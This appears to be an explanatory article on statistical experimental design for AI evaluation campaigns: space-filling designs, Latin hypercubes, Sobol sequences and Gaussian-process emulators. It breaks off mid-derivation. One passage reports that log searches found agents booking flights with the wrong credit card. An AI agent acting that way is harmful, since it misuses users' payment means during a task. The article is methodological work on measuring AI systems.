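# Space-filling and sequential experimental designs for evaluating AI systems across many configurations on a fixed budget

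## An evaluation campaign as an experiment with a budget

Experimental design is the part of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to make. Some of its methods suit systems that have far more possible settings than anyone can afford to test. A space-filling design spreads a small number of runs, fixed in advance, evenly over the range of settings. A sequential design chooses each new run, or batch of runs, based on earlier results. Statisticians developed many of these methods for slow computer simulations of physical processes. People who evaluate AI systems now have a similar problem, because the same system can operate with many different prompts, tools and sampling settings, and every test costs money.

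### Why one score describes one configuration

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result usually appears as a single number next to the name of a model. That number depends on more than the model. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a stated accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The research organisation Epoch AI ran the same model on the benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, since people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. At 0 the model takes the likeliest word almost every time.)

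Software libraries that run the same benchmark can have different default settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four libraries for GPQA Diamond. The wording of the question is different in each, and the default temperature is 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

A score therefore applies to a configuration, which is one complete choice of everything the evaluator can set, including the model, prompt, sampling settings, tools, token budget and environment. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks for AI agents, similarly defines a configuration as a base model together with its invocation parameters, so one model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two configurations. Each of its 27 configurations was run once on each of 220 tasks, for a total of 5,940 runs.

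For agents, a large part of the configuration is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the score gave almost no information about the model. The scaffold retried failed calls, removed duplicate rows and assembled the final answer by fixed rules. Two different models both scored 97.5 with it, and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8. The similarity may be partly due to the scoring, which graded the form of the output without checking whether the submitted values were correct.

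### What an evaluator can vary

A factor is one of the things that the evaluator varies, and its possible values are its levels. Factors come in different kinds.

| Factor | Kind | Examples of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Continuous | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Token budget (how much text the model may process in one attempt) | Continuous, usually on a logarithmic scale | 1 million, 10 million |
| Reasoning effort | Ordered categories | low, medium, high |
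| Scaffold | Category | a specialised coding agent, a general-purpose agent |
| Tool set | Category | browser only, browser and code interpreter |
| Model and the company hosting it | Category | the developer's own service, a third-party host |
| Environment | Category | software container, virtual machine |
| Prompt wording | Text | any phrasing of the instructions |

The kind of factor matters because most designs for simulations rely on distance. A temperature of 0.5 is halfway between 0 and 1, but two scaffolds have no midpoint. Prompt wordings are even harder to handle because they have no obvious order or limits, and any list of them is a sample from an unlimited number of possible wordings.

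Token budget is the continuous factor with the best-documented effect. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. The institute also estimated that frontier models with 2.5 million tokens have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take people roughly 2 hours, and that with 50 million tokens they reach the same rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. On the health benchmark HealthBench, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, which were ten to a thousand times larger than typical benchmark defaults, so many published scores would probably rise with a larger budget.

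Evaluators do not control every factor on the list. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) set the temperature to 1 for all its models, and several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, accept no other value. A setting can also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI requested three levels of reasoning effort through an intermediary, one host did not receive the setting correctly, so all three levels performed the same. Agents add factors that simple question-answering lacks. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, names scaffolding design and the configuration of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which an agent works.

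### An illustration with 4,000 configurations

Suppose an evaluator wants to test one model with five temperatures, five token budgets, 20 prompt wordings, four scaffolds and two tool sets. That makes 5 × 5 × 20 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 configurations. Each should attempt 200 tasks drawn from a large pool, and each attempt either passes or fails. The full grid needs 800,000 attempts, which would cost $400,000 at 50 cents each. The evaluator has $10,000, enough for 20,000 attempts, or 100 configurations at 200 tasks each.

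Fifty cents is a low price for an agent's attempt. The 21,730 attempts in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At $10 per attempt, the evaluator's budget would cover only five configurations. A flat price is also a simplification, because attempts with large token budgets tend to cost more.

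A run is one attempt by one configuration at one task, and it produces one score. The evaluator can divide 20,000 runs in several ways. The last column below gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, for a configuration that truly passes half the tasks in the pool.

| Configurations tested | Tasks for each | Share of the grid | Standard error of one configuration's score |
|---|---|---|---|
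| 100 | 200 | 2.5% | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 25% | 11 points |
| 4,000 | 5 | 100% | 22 points |

On a fixed budget, the evaluator can measure a few configurations precisely or many imprecisely. Which is better depends on the purpose of the campaign and on how well results from the tested configurations predict results for the others.

A little notation helps here. Write *x* for a configuration and *Y* for the score of one run. Then

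*Y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*

where *f* is the response surface, the function that gives the true expected score for every configuration, and *ε* is noise with an average of zero. In the example, *f*(*x*) is the pass rate that configuration *x* would reach over the whole pool of tasks with unlimited runs. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, calls this kind of target generalized accuracy, and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark.

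The noise has two parts. Some tasks are harder than others, so the score depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to draw. The model may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A replicate, meaning a repeated run of the same configuration on the same task, reduces only the second part. If the variance between tasks is *B* and the variance within a task is *W*, then *m* tasks with *r* runs each give an average score with variance

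*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mr*).

For a fixed number of runs *mr*, the second term does not change and the first is smallest when *r* = 1. New tasks are therefore better than replicates for an evaluator who cares only about the pass rate over a large pool. However, replicates are needed to separate the two parts of the noise. NIST gives an example in which a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of questions, but answered individual questions more consistently in one group (word problems about small tables) than in the other (logical fallacies). *SQBench*, with one run per task, could not have detected such a difference.

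The remaining two terms describe the shape of the surface. Suppose that two of the scaffolds and the two tool sets have these true pass rates, averaged over the other factors:

| | Tool set 1 | Tool set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Scaffold B | 44 | 38 | 41 |
| Average | 42 | 44 | 43 |

A main effect is the average change in score from changing one factor, taken over all settings of the others. Here the main effect of moving to tool set 2 is a gain of 2 points, the average of a 10-point gain for scaffold A and a 6-point loss for scaffold B. An interaction is the part of the score that depends on a combination of factors and not on each separately. Scaffold A averages 2 points above the overall average of 43, and tool set 2 averages 1 point above it, so adding the separate effects predicts 46 for the two together. The true rate is 50, and the extra 4 points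 are the interaction.

Interactions make it risky to vary one factor at a time. An evaluator who starts from scaffold B with tool set 1, which scores 44, sees the score fall after changing either the tools or the scaffold alone, and may never try changing both, which gives the best result in the table. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, warn of this missed opportunity. Such interactions do occur with AI agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested two scaffolds on a web-navigation benchmark and found that Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

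### Different goals need different designs

Koehler and Owen list several reasons for experimenting on a computer program, and most of them carry over to AI systems. The simplest is to estimate an average over all configurations, weighted by how often each will occur in use. If every run uses a new random configuration and a new random task, 20,000 runs give the average with a standard error of at most 0.35 points, however large the grid is. Using the same number of runs to test 100 random configurations on 200 tasks each would give a less accurate estimate. If the true scores of configurations typically differ from their average by 10 points, the random choice of 100 configurations alone adds an error of about 1 point.

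A quantile, such as the pass rate that 90% of configurations exceed, is harder to estimate. With five tasks per configuration, noise alone would scatter the observed scores widely, and the raw results would make the poor configurations look much worse than they are. The evaluator needs either more tasks per configuration or a statistical model that removes the noise.

To map the whole surface, the evaluator has to predict results for the 3,900 configurations that the budget leaves untested. It helps to spread the tested configurations well across the space and to fit an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the untested results and estimates the error of each prediction. The emulator is usually a Gaussian process, a probability model for unknown functions.

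An evaluator looking for the best configuration has little use for precise scores on mediocre ones. If a configuration fails its first 20 tasks, it makes sense to drop it and use its remaining 180 runs on others, which only a sequential design allows. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) treats this search as a series of decisions about which configuration to test next and when to stop. Finding the worst configuration is the same problem with the scores reversed.

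Finally, a campaign may aim to discover failures. Suppose that 40 of the 4,000 configurations have a serious fault. A random sample of 100 configurations would miss all 40 a little more than a third of the time. For this aim, coverage and the choice of what to record matter more than precision. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs of their agents and found that some had used the wrong credit card to book flights. A benchmark may give such a run the same failing score as one in which the agent declined to answer.

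### The same problem in computer simulation

In the 1970s, some of the codes that simulated fluid flow at Los Alamos took several hours on the fastest computers of the time to produce a single output. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000; first published in 1979) examined ways of choosing the inputs when only a few runs are possible. One was the Latin hypercube, which divides each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and uses every slice exactly once. The test case was a reactor-safety code that simulated a burst water pipe, with four inputs and 16 runs per design. This code was fast enough that the whole comparison could be repeated 50 times in seven hours of computing.

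Ten years later, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, reviewed methods that treat a simulator's output as if a random process had generated it. This gave a basis for predicting the output at untested inputs and for choosing which inputs to run. *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a textbook on emulators, demonstrates the benefit with a nine-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. A grid with ten levels of each input would need a billion runs. An emulator trained on 1,000 well-spread runs produced a map of wing weight across two of the inputs that looked identical to one made from 10,000 direct calculations.

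The wing formula, however, is smooth and returns the same number whenever it is run with the same inputs. An AI agent's results may change abruptly between similar configurations and vary between identical runs. Whether the methods still work for an agent depends largely on four assumptions.

Smoothness is the idea that similar configurations have similar scores. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) repeated a set of card games between language-model agents, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.2 and keeping the prompts and scoring the same. One measure of the Qwen model's beliefs barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.252. But a measure of how often the OLMo model's play ignored the state of the game dropped from 1.00 to 0.00 in one of the games. Temperature 0 may be a special case because it removes nearly all randomness, but the result suggests that smoothness can depend on what the evaluator measures.

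Many designs also rely on additivity, meaning that main effects account for most of the surface and interactions are small. This leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. In the running example, the surface has 32 unknowns if every level of every factor has its own separate effect, and 100 configurations are enough to estimate them. Allowing each pair of factors to interact raises the count to 311, which is too many to estimate from 100 configurations without a further assumption.

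Standard error formulas usually assume that the error in one run is independent of the error in another. Xie and colleagues, for example, model configurations as independent. But when configurations attempt the same 200 tasks, their scores all depend on which tasks happened to be sampled, and technical faults can affect many runs together. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, some of the companies returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6. These errors counted as failures and substantially lowered the scores obtained through those companies.

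The last assumption is that the input region is known and fixed. McKay and colleagues assumed that each input had a known probability distribution, and in their test case each varied over a given range. Prompt wordings have no such range. The system can also change during a campaign. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this when some providers replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without giving notice or changing the model's name.

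## What is proved about space-filling designs

If an evaluator can test only 100 of 4,000 configurations, choosing them at random leaves clusters and gaps. For example, if the evaluator picks five temperatures independently at random between 0 and 1 and divides that range into five equal parts, there is a 96% chance that at least one part contains none of them. Space-filling designs prevent such gaps, and mathematicians have proved several theorems about how much this helps. Some concern the average score over all configurations, and others concern predictions for individual configurations, which are much harder to get right when there are many factors.

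### How to build a Latin hypercube

A Latin hypercube with *n* points takes three steps:

1. Cut the range of each factor into *n* equal slices and number them from 1 to *n*.
2. For each factor, write the numbers 1 to *n* in random order. The first number in each list gives the slices for the first configuration, the second number gives the slices for the second configuration, and so on.
3. Choose a value inside each slice, either at random or in the middle.

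Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, write the result as a formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value of factor *j* in configuration *i* is

*x*<sub>ij</sub> = (*l*<sub>ij</sub> − *u*<sub>ij</sub>)/*n*

where *l*<sub>ij</sub> is the slice number and *u*<sub>ij</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1, or 0.5 for the middle of the slice.

Suppose that the two factors are temperature, from 0 to 1, and token budget, from 1 million to 32 million. On a logarithmic scale, each of the five budget slices is one doubling. The temperature slices can stay in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, since only the pairing matters. If the random order for the budget is 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, the design is:

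| Configuration | Temperature slice | Budget slice | Temperature | Token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.8 million |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 11.3 million |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 million |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 5.7 million |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 22.6 million |

A full grid would need 25 configurations to cover the same five values of each factor. A third factor would need one more random order, but no more configurations. McKay and colleagues saw a particular advantage when only a few inputs matter. The design covers the range of every input, so the evaluator does not have to know in advance which ones matter.

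A design can meet this definition and still cover the space poorly. If the random order for the budget had been 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, all five configurations would lie on a diagonal, from a low temperature with a small budget to a high temperature with a large one. This would still be a Latin hypercube, since every slice of each factor contains one point. But if scores rose along the diagonal, the evaluator could not tell whether the temperature or the budget caused the increase, and would have no data on high temperatures with small budgets.

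Only two of the 120 possible orders give an exact diagonal, but near-diagonals are more common. In *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, Lin and Tang (2014) give a five-point, three-factor example in which the slice numbers of two factors have a correlation of −0.7.

### Maximin and minimax distance

One remedy is to choose a maximin Latin hypercube, which keeps one point in every slice and makes the distance between the two closest points as large as possible. A general maximin design also maximizes this distance, but without requiring one point in every slice. If both ranges have length 1, the two closest points in the table are 0.45 apart, compared with 0.28 for neighbours on the diagonal.

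The design in the table is the best possible for five points at the centers of their slices. The point in the middle budget slice always has another point one temperature slice away and at most two budget slices away, so the distance between them is at most √5 slices, or 0.45.

Morris and Mitchell (1992), in *Exploratory Designs for Computational Experiments*, give a reason to keep the slices: maximin designs without this restriction often have most of their points in the corners of the region. With eight points and seven factors, for example, a maximin design can have every factor at only its lowest and highest values. If only one factor turns out to matter, the eight points test just two different settings.

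Morris and Mitchell were writing about simulators without noise, where repeating a setting gives no new information. They acknowledge that in physical experiments the repeats at least help with estimation. AI evaluations are also noisy, so the objection that corner designs repeat settings is weaker there. But a design with two levels still cannot detect a score that peaks in the middle of a range.

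The usual way to find a maximin Latin hypercube is trial and error. Morris and Mitchell's algorithm starts from a random Latin hypercube and swaps two values of one factor. It keeps the swap if the design improves, and sometimes even if the design gets slightly worse, so that the search does not get stuck. This takes negligible computation compared with running the configurations. Deng and colleagues timed a current program on a laptop, and generating 100 designs and keeping the best one took about four minutes for 100 points in six factors and 74 minutes for 300 points in nine factors.

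A minimax design instead minimizes the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any place in the region to the nearest tested point. The fill distance is 0.51 for the design in the table and 0.71 for the diagonal. In both designs, one of the places furthest from any tested point is the corner with a temperature of 1 and a budget of 1 million.

Minimax designs are less common in practice, partly because checking the fill distance requires searching the whole region, whereas checking the smallest distance between points involves only the points. However, a good maximin design cannot be very bad by the minimax standard. Two inequalities in *Minimax and maximin space-filling designs* (Pronzato, 2017) together imply that a maximin design with as few closest pairs as possible has a fill distance at most twice the smallest achievable with one point fewer.

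*Interleaved lattice-based maximin distance designs* (He, 2018) lists another reason for the popularity of maximin designs, a theorem that Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker published in 1990. It concerns a Gaussian process in which the correlation between two scores falls with the distance between their configurations. A design is D-optimal if it maximises the determinant of the matrix of correlations between its scores. Roughly, a large determinant means that the scores duplicate little of each other's information. If every correlation is raised to a power θ, the correlations weaken as θ grows, and in the limit the D-optimal designs are the maximin designs with the fewest pairs of configurations at the minimum distance.

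The reason is fairly simple. When all the correlations *r*<sub>ij</sub> between different points are small, the determinant is approximately

1 − Σ *r*<sub>ij</sub>²

where the sum runs over all pairs of points. As θ grows, the largest correlations come to dominate the sum, and these belong to the closest pairs. To keep the determinant large, the design must first move the closest points apart and then reduce the number of pairs at that distance.

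When correlation is weak, the surface is rugged, and one score is of little help in predicting the scores nearby. The theorem therefore applies to the case where an emulator is least useful. It does not establish which design is best when the surface is smooth.

### Coverage when only some factors matter

Maximin designs spread points out in the full space, but they can look much worse when some of the factors have no effect. Suppose that two configurations differ by 0.9 in temperature and by 0.01 in budget. They are far apart, but if only the budget matters, they are almost the same test. Joseph, Gul and Ba (2015), in *Maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, proposed designs that guard against this for every subset of factors. A maximum-projection design minimises

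( average over all pairs of 1 / ∏ (*x*<sub>il</sub> − *x*<sub>jl</sub>)² )<sup>1/d</sup>

where *d* is the number of factors and the product runs over all of them. Because the differences are multiplied, one tiny difference is enough to make the penalty large. The pair just described contributes 1/(0.9 × 0.01)², or about 12,000. A pair that differs by 0.6 in both factors is slightly closer together, but contributes only about 8. If two points have the same value of any factor, the penalty is infinite. The formula therefore cannot handle a factor with only two levels, such as a choice between two tool sets, without some modification.

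Orthogonal arrays offer more rigid protection. An orthogonal array of strength two is a table of settings in which every pair of levels of any two factors occurs equally often. Lin and Tang show a Latin hypercube with nine points and four factors, built from such an array by Tang's 1993 method. If the square of possible settings for any two of the factors is divided into a three-by-three grid of equal boxes, each box contains exactly one point. The drawback is that the number of points must be a multiple of the square of the number of levels, so with three levels it must be a multiple of nine.

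### Sobol sequences

Low-discrepancy sequences come from numerical integration, which estimates a function's average from a limited number of points. The star discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between the share of the points that a box contains and its share of the volume. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality states that the error of the estimated average is at most the star discrepancy multiplied by a measure of how much the function varies.

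Sobol sequences, the best-known kind, achieve even coverage in blocks whose sizes are powers of two. Lin and Tang give a two-factor example. If the unit square is cut into eight equal rectangles, in any of the four ways that use only repeated halving, each rectangle contains exactly one of the first eight points. The next eight points have the same property, and all 16 together are balanced over rectangles half as large. An evaluator who does not know how long the budget will last can therefore stop or continue at the end of a block. By contrast, if a single point is added to a Latin hypercube, its slices no longer contain exactly one point each.

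For *n* points in *d* factors, the error bound for these sequences shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)<sup>d</sup>/*n*. The typical error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, which is slower for large enough *n*. However, Owen (1998) notes in *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo* that the bound grows until *n* reaches *e*<sup>d</sup>, which is about 150 points for five factors and 22,000 for ten. He cites one set of experiments in which the practical advantage usually disappeared by about eight factors. Other researchers found large gains on some financial calculations with 360 inputs. One explanation is that such functions can be nearly additive, meaning they are close to a sum of functions of one input each.

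A fixed sequence also provides no estimate of its own error. Owen randomises the sequence in a way that preserves its even coverage, repeats this a few times, and measures how much the resulting averages differ. The repeats use up runs, but an evaluator needs them to report a standard error.

### How much the average improves

The theorems about Latin hypercubes compare them with simple random sampling. Let σ² be the variance of the true scores across all configurations. If an evaluator measures *n* random configurations without error and averages their scores, the average has variance σ²/*n*.

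McKay and colleagues proved that if the function is monotone in each input, the average output over a Latin hypercube never has a larger variance than the average over the same number of independent random points. Monotone means that raising one input always raises the output or always lowers it, whatever the other inputs are. The proof relies on two points of a Latin hypercube never sharing a slice of any input's range. If one point has a high value of some input, the other is a little more likely to have a low value. For a monotone function, this makes their outputs negatively correlated, or at worst uncorrelated, so high and low outputs partly cancel in the average.

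In their simulation of a burst pipe, the standard deviation of the estimated mean was roughly a quarter of its value under random sampling, so the variance was roughly a sixteenth as large. This is a far larger reduction than the theorem guarantees.

Many AI settings probably fail the monotonicity condition. In the earlier illustration, tool set 2 raises scaffold A's score by 10 points and lowers scaffold B's by 6, so the score is not monotone in the choice of tools. Drew and Homem-de-Mello mention an extension by Hoshino and Takemura that allows one input to violate the condition. That extension does not cover this case, because the effect of the scaffold also changes direction depending on the tools.

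A theorem from Stein (1987), in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*, needs no monotonicity. It starts by splitting the response surface into parts:

*f*(*x*) = μ + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>d</sub>(*x*<sub>d</sub>) + *r*(*x*)

Here μ is the overall average, each *f*<sub>j</sub> is the main effect of one factor, and *r* contains all the interactions. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to σ². Stein proved that the variance of the estimated mean is the variance of *r* divided by *n*, plus a term that shrinks faster than 1/*n*. The main effects therefore contribute almost nothing to it when *n* is large.

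This gives a convenient working rule. Let *a* be the share of σ² that comes from the main effects. The variance of *r* is then (1 − *a*)σ², so the variance of the estimated mean is about

(1 − *a*)σ²/*n*

or 1 − *a* times the random-sampling value. If *a* is 0.9, the variance falls to a tenth, and an evaluator would need ten times as many random configurations to do equally well. If *a* is 0.5, the variance falls only to a half.

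A function from Owen's paper works well as an example. Let *x* be the token budget and *t* the temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the true score in per cent is

30 + 20*x* + 10*t* − 16*xt*

The average is 41. The main effects are 12(*x* − 0.5) and 2(*t* − 0.5), with variances of 12 and 0.33, and the interaction has a variance of 1.78. The additive share *a* is therefore 12.33/14.11, or 0.87, and a large Latin hypercube would have about an eighth of the variance of random sampling.

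The five-point design in the table illustrates this. Its budgets and temperatures each average exactly 0.5 on the scale, so the two main effects cause no error. The interaction causes a small error, and the estimated average is 40.4. The diagonal design gives an estimate of 39.7. Five random configurations would typically miss the true average by 1.7 points.

The two scaffolds and two tool sets are a less favourable case. Their main effects have variances of 4 and 1, and their interaction has a variance of 16. The additive share is only 0.24, so a Latin hypercube would remove less than a quarter of the variance.

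Owen proved in 1997 that the variance under Latin hypercube sampling is never more than σ²/(*n* − 1), which is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the random-sampling value. This bound holds even if the surface has no additive part or *n* is too small for Stein's result to apply. At worst, the variance is 25% higher than under random sampling with five configurations and about 1% higher with 100. A Latin hypercube is therefore a safe choice for estimating an average in a campaign of any reasonable size.

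Tang's designs can reduce the variance further. For a continuous surface, basing the Latin hypercube on an orthogonal array of strength two removes the variance due to main effects and interactions between pairs of factors, leaving only the variance due to interactions among three or more factors. Owen's example has no such interactions, so almost all of the variance would disappear once *n* is large.

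These results apply to the variance caused by the choice of configurations. Run-to-run noise is unaffected, and whether that matters depends on how the evaluator divides the runs. The following example again uses a budget of 20,000 runs, with true scores that typically differ from their average by 10 points. If the average pass rate is a half, the noise variance of a single pass-or-fail run is then about 2,400 squared points. The example also assumes that every configuration draws its own tasks and that *a* is 0.9.

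| Use of 20,000 runs | Standard error, random configurations | Standard error, Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|
| 100 configurations, 200 tasks each | 1.06 points | 0.47 points |
| 20,000 draws of a configuration, one task each | 0.35 points | 0.35 points |

The Latin hypercube more than halves the error when there are only 100 configurations. When every run uses a fresh draw, almost all of the error is noise, and the choice of design hardly matters. The same applies to Sobol sequences, because their fast convergence rates are for functions without noise, and the error from noise still shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

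### How well a design supports predictions

The fill distance, *h*, matters to an evaluator who wants to map the whole surface. Suppose that the true score never changes by more than *L* points per unit of distance. The simplest prediction for any configuration is the score of the nearest tested one. Pronzato points out that, without noise, the error of this prediction is at most *Lh*. If *L* is 20, the five-point design in the table guarantees an error of at most about 10 points anywhere, compared with 14 for the diagonal.

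Emulators have a similar guarantee. Deng and colleagues quote a theorem from Wendland (2004) in which the largest error is at most

*C* × *h*<sup>p</sup> × ‖*f*‖

The constant *C* does not depend on the design. The power *p* is larger if the kernel, the rule for how correlation falls with distance, assumes a smoother surface. The last term, the norm of *f*, measures how poorly the true surface fits that kernel. Evaluators do not know this norm, so they cannot use the theorem to calculate the error in points. The theorem still proves that the error shrinks as the fill distance shrinks, if the surface is as smooth as the kernel assumes.

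If the true surface is rougher than that, a different bound applies. Deng and colleagues describe a result by Tuo and Wang (2020) for one common family of kernels, in which the bound also grows with the ratio of the fill distance to the smallest distance between points. This gives the evaluator a reason to avoid both close pairs (the maximin criterion) and large gaps (the minimax criterion).

Unfortunately, the fill distance is hard to reduce when there are many factors. If a design has fill distance *h*, then balls of radius *h* around its *n* points must cover the whole region. A ball in *d* dimensions has volume *V*<sub>d</sub>*h*<sup>d</sup>, where *V*<sub>d</sub> is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a region of volume 1, this means that

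*n* ≥ 1/(*V*<sub>d</sub>*h*<sup>d</sup>)

Halving *h* multiplies the right-hand side by 2<sup>d</sup>. Using 2<sup>d</sup> times as many points is also enough to halve a design's fill distance, because we can cut the region into 2<sup>d</sup> boxes with sides half as long and put a half-size copy of the design in each one.

| Number of factors | Lower limit on the fill distance with 100 points | Points needed to halve the fill distance of a 100-point design |
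|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 400 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 102,400 |

With 100 points in five continuous factors, some configurations are at least 0.29 away from anything tested, where 1 is the full range of a factor. Halving that distance would take 3,200 points, close to the 4,000 configurations in the earlier illustration.

Another problem in high dimensions, described by Pronzato, is that volume concentrates along the border. In a box with ten factors, 65% of the volume has at least one factor within 5% of either end of its range. Most configurations in an evenly spread design will therefore have at least one fairly extreme setting, and these may not be the configurations the evaluator cares about most.

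Pronzato gets around the difficulty by assuming that the surface depends on only a few factors and simple interactions between them, and by using an emulator that reflects this. Estimating an average is much easier. The number of factors does not appear in the 1 − *a* rule, so a Latin hypercube can work well with 50 factors if their effects are mostly additive.

### Independent factors, distances and boxes

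The theorems about averages assume that the factors vary independently, which is the only case McKay and colleagues considered. In real use, settings tend to go together. Suppose half of users combine scaffold A with tool set 2 and the other half combine scaffold B with tool set 1. The average score in use would be (50 + 44)/2 = 47. A standard Latin hypercube combines scaffolds and tools at random, so its estimate would approach 43, the average of all four combinations, and testing more configurations would not correct this error. Stein's paper describes how to construct Latin hypercubes for dependent inputs, but the evaluator has to know how the settings depend on each other.

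Distance-based designs need a meaningful distance between configurations, and defining one involves some arbitrary choices even for continuous factors. Scaling every range to length 1 treats the full range of temperatures as being as important as the full range of budgets. Using a logarithmic scale for the budget changes which configurations count as close. One recommendation is to give more weight to the factors with stronger effects, if the evaluator has a reasonable idea in advance which ones those are.

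Distance is harder to define for categorical factors. Numbering four scaffolds from 1 to 4 makes scaffold 1 appear closer to scaffold 2 than to scaffold 4, and a different numbering would give a different design. One alternative is to count the factors on which two configurations differ. This is a natural choice when every factor has two levels, and John, Johnson and Moore (1995) found minimax designs for that case that compare well with classical ones. But when a design mixes categorical and continuous factors, the evaluator still has to decide how large a difference in temperature should count as equal to a change of scaffold.

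The theorems about averages do not have this problem, because they involve no distances. With 100 slices and four scaffolds, the first 25 slices can stand for scaffold A, the next 25 for scaffold B, and so on. Stein's result and the 1 − *a* rule still hold. However, the 25 configurations with scaffold A are not guaranteed to cover the temperatures and budgets evenly.

Sliced Latin hypercubes are a solution to this. Each category has its own small Latin hypercube, called a slice of the design, and together they form a larger one. Here is an example with two tool sets and six configurations, where the numbers refer to sixths of each range:

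| Tool set | Temperature | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |

The six configurations together have exactly one value in each sixth of each range. Within each tool set, the three configurations have exactly one value in each third of each range. The evaluator can therefore analyse each tool set separately or combine the results.

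With several categorical factors, the number of slices quickly becomes too large. The 20 prompt wordings, four scaffolds and two tool sets in the earlier illustration make 160 combinations, and 100 configurations cannot cover them all. Deng and colleagues recommend marginally coupled designs for this situation. These require good coverage within each level of each categorical factor, but not within each combination of levels. An orthogonal array sets the categorical levels. Here the number of configurations would have to be a multiple of 80, since each of the 80 pairs of a wording and a scaffold must occur equally often. With 80 configurations, each wording would get four, each scaffold 20 and each tool set 40.

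These designs ensure that every category gets a fair test, but they do not define a distance between categories, so the fill-distance bounds still apply only within a single combination of categories. The theorems can cover an average over the 20 listed prompt wordings, but not wordings the evaluator never listed.

Finally, a Latin hypercube assumes that the region is a box, in which every value of one factor can occur with every value of another. This can fail because some AI models accept only one temperature, and some tools work only with certain scaffolds. Deleting forbidden configurations from a finished design is a poor solution. If a provider did not allow budgets above 16 million tokens at temperatures above 0.8, the five-point design would lose its last configuration and have no test in the top fifth of either range, even though most settings there are allowed.

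The losses can be much larger. Deng and colleagues give the example of a simulator for prosthetic devices in which two of the rotation angles must lie within a diamond. The diamond fills half of the rectangle around it, so a design for the rectangle would lose about half of its points.

Constrained designs spread the points within the allowed region from the start. An algorithm Kang published in 2019 changes one factor of one point at a time and considers only the values that the constraints permit. It works even if the region has holes or consists of separate pieces. The evaluator gets the full number of usable configurations and a small fill distance. Wendland's bound can still apply, since it requires only a bounded region without infinitely sharp corners, not a box. But forbidden combinations make the factors dependent, so the 1 − *a* rule no longer holds in its current form.

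## What is proved about Gaussian-process emulation and sequential choice

Once an evaluator has scores for a well-spread set of configurations, a Gaussian process can predict scores for the rest. Its error estimates can also help the evaluator choose further runs. Geologists developed the method in the early 1960s to predict ore concentrations between drill holes, and called it kriging. Sacks and colleagues popularised it for computer simulations in 1989.

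### From two scores to a prediction

A Gaussian process begins with assumptions about the surface before any run, known as the prior. The prior mean μ is the score the evaluator would guess for any configuration. The prior variance τ² describes how far true scores typically lie from that guess. The kernel *K* gives the correlation between the true scores of two configurations. A common choice for one factor is the squared-exponential kernel:

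*K*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²/(2ℓ²))

Here ℓ is the length-scale. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.14 at twice that distance. With several factors, each has its own length-scale, and the terms inside the exponential add up. A factor with a very long length-scale hardly matters.

Runs then update the prior into a posterior. Let **y** be the list of observed scores, **K** the table of correlations between the tested configurations, and **k** the list of correlations between those configurations and a new one, *x*. The posterior mean, which serves as the prediction, and the posterior variance are

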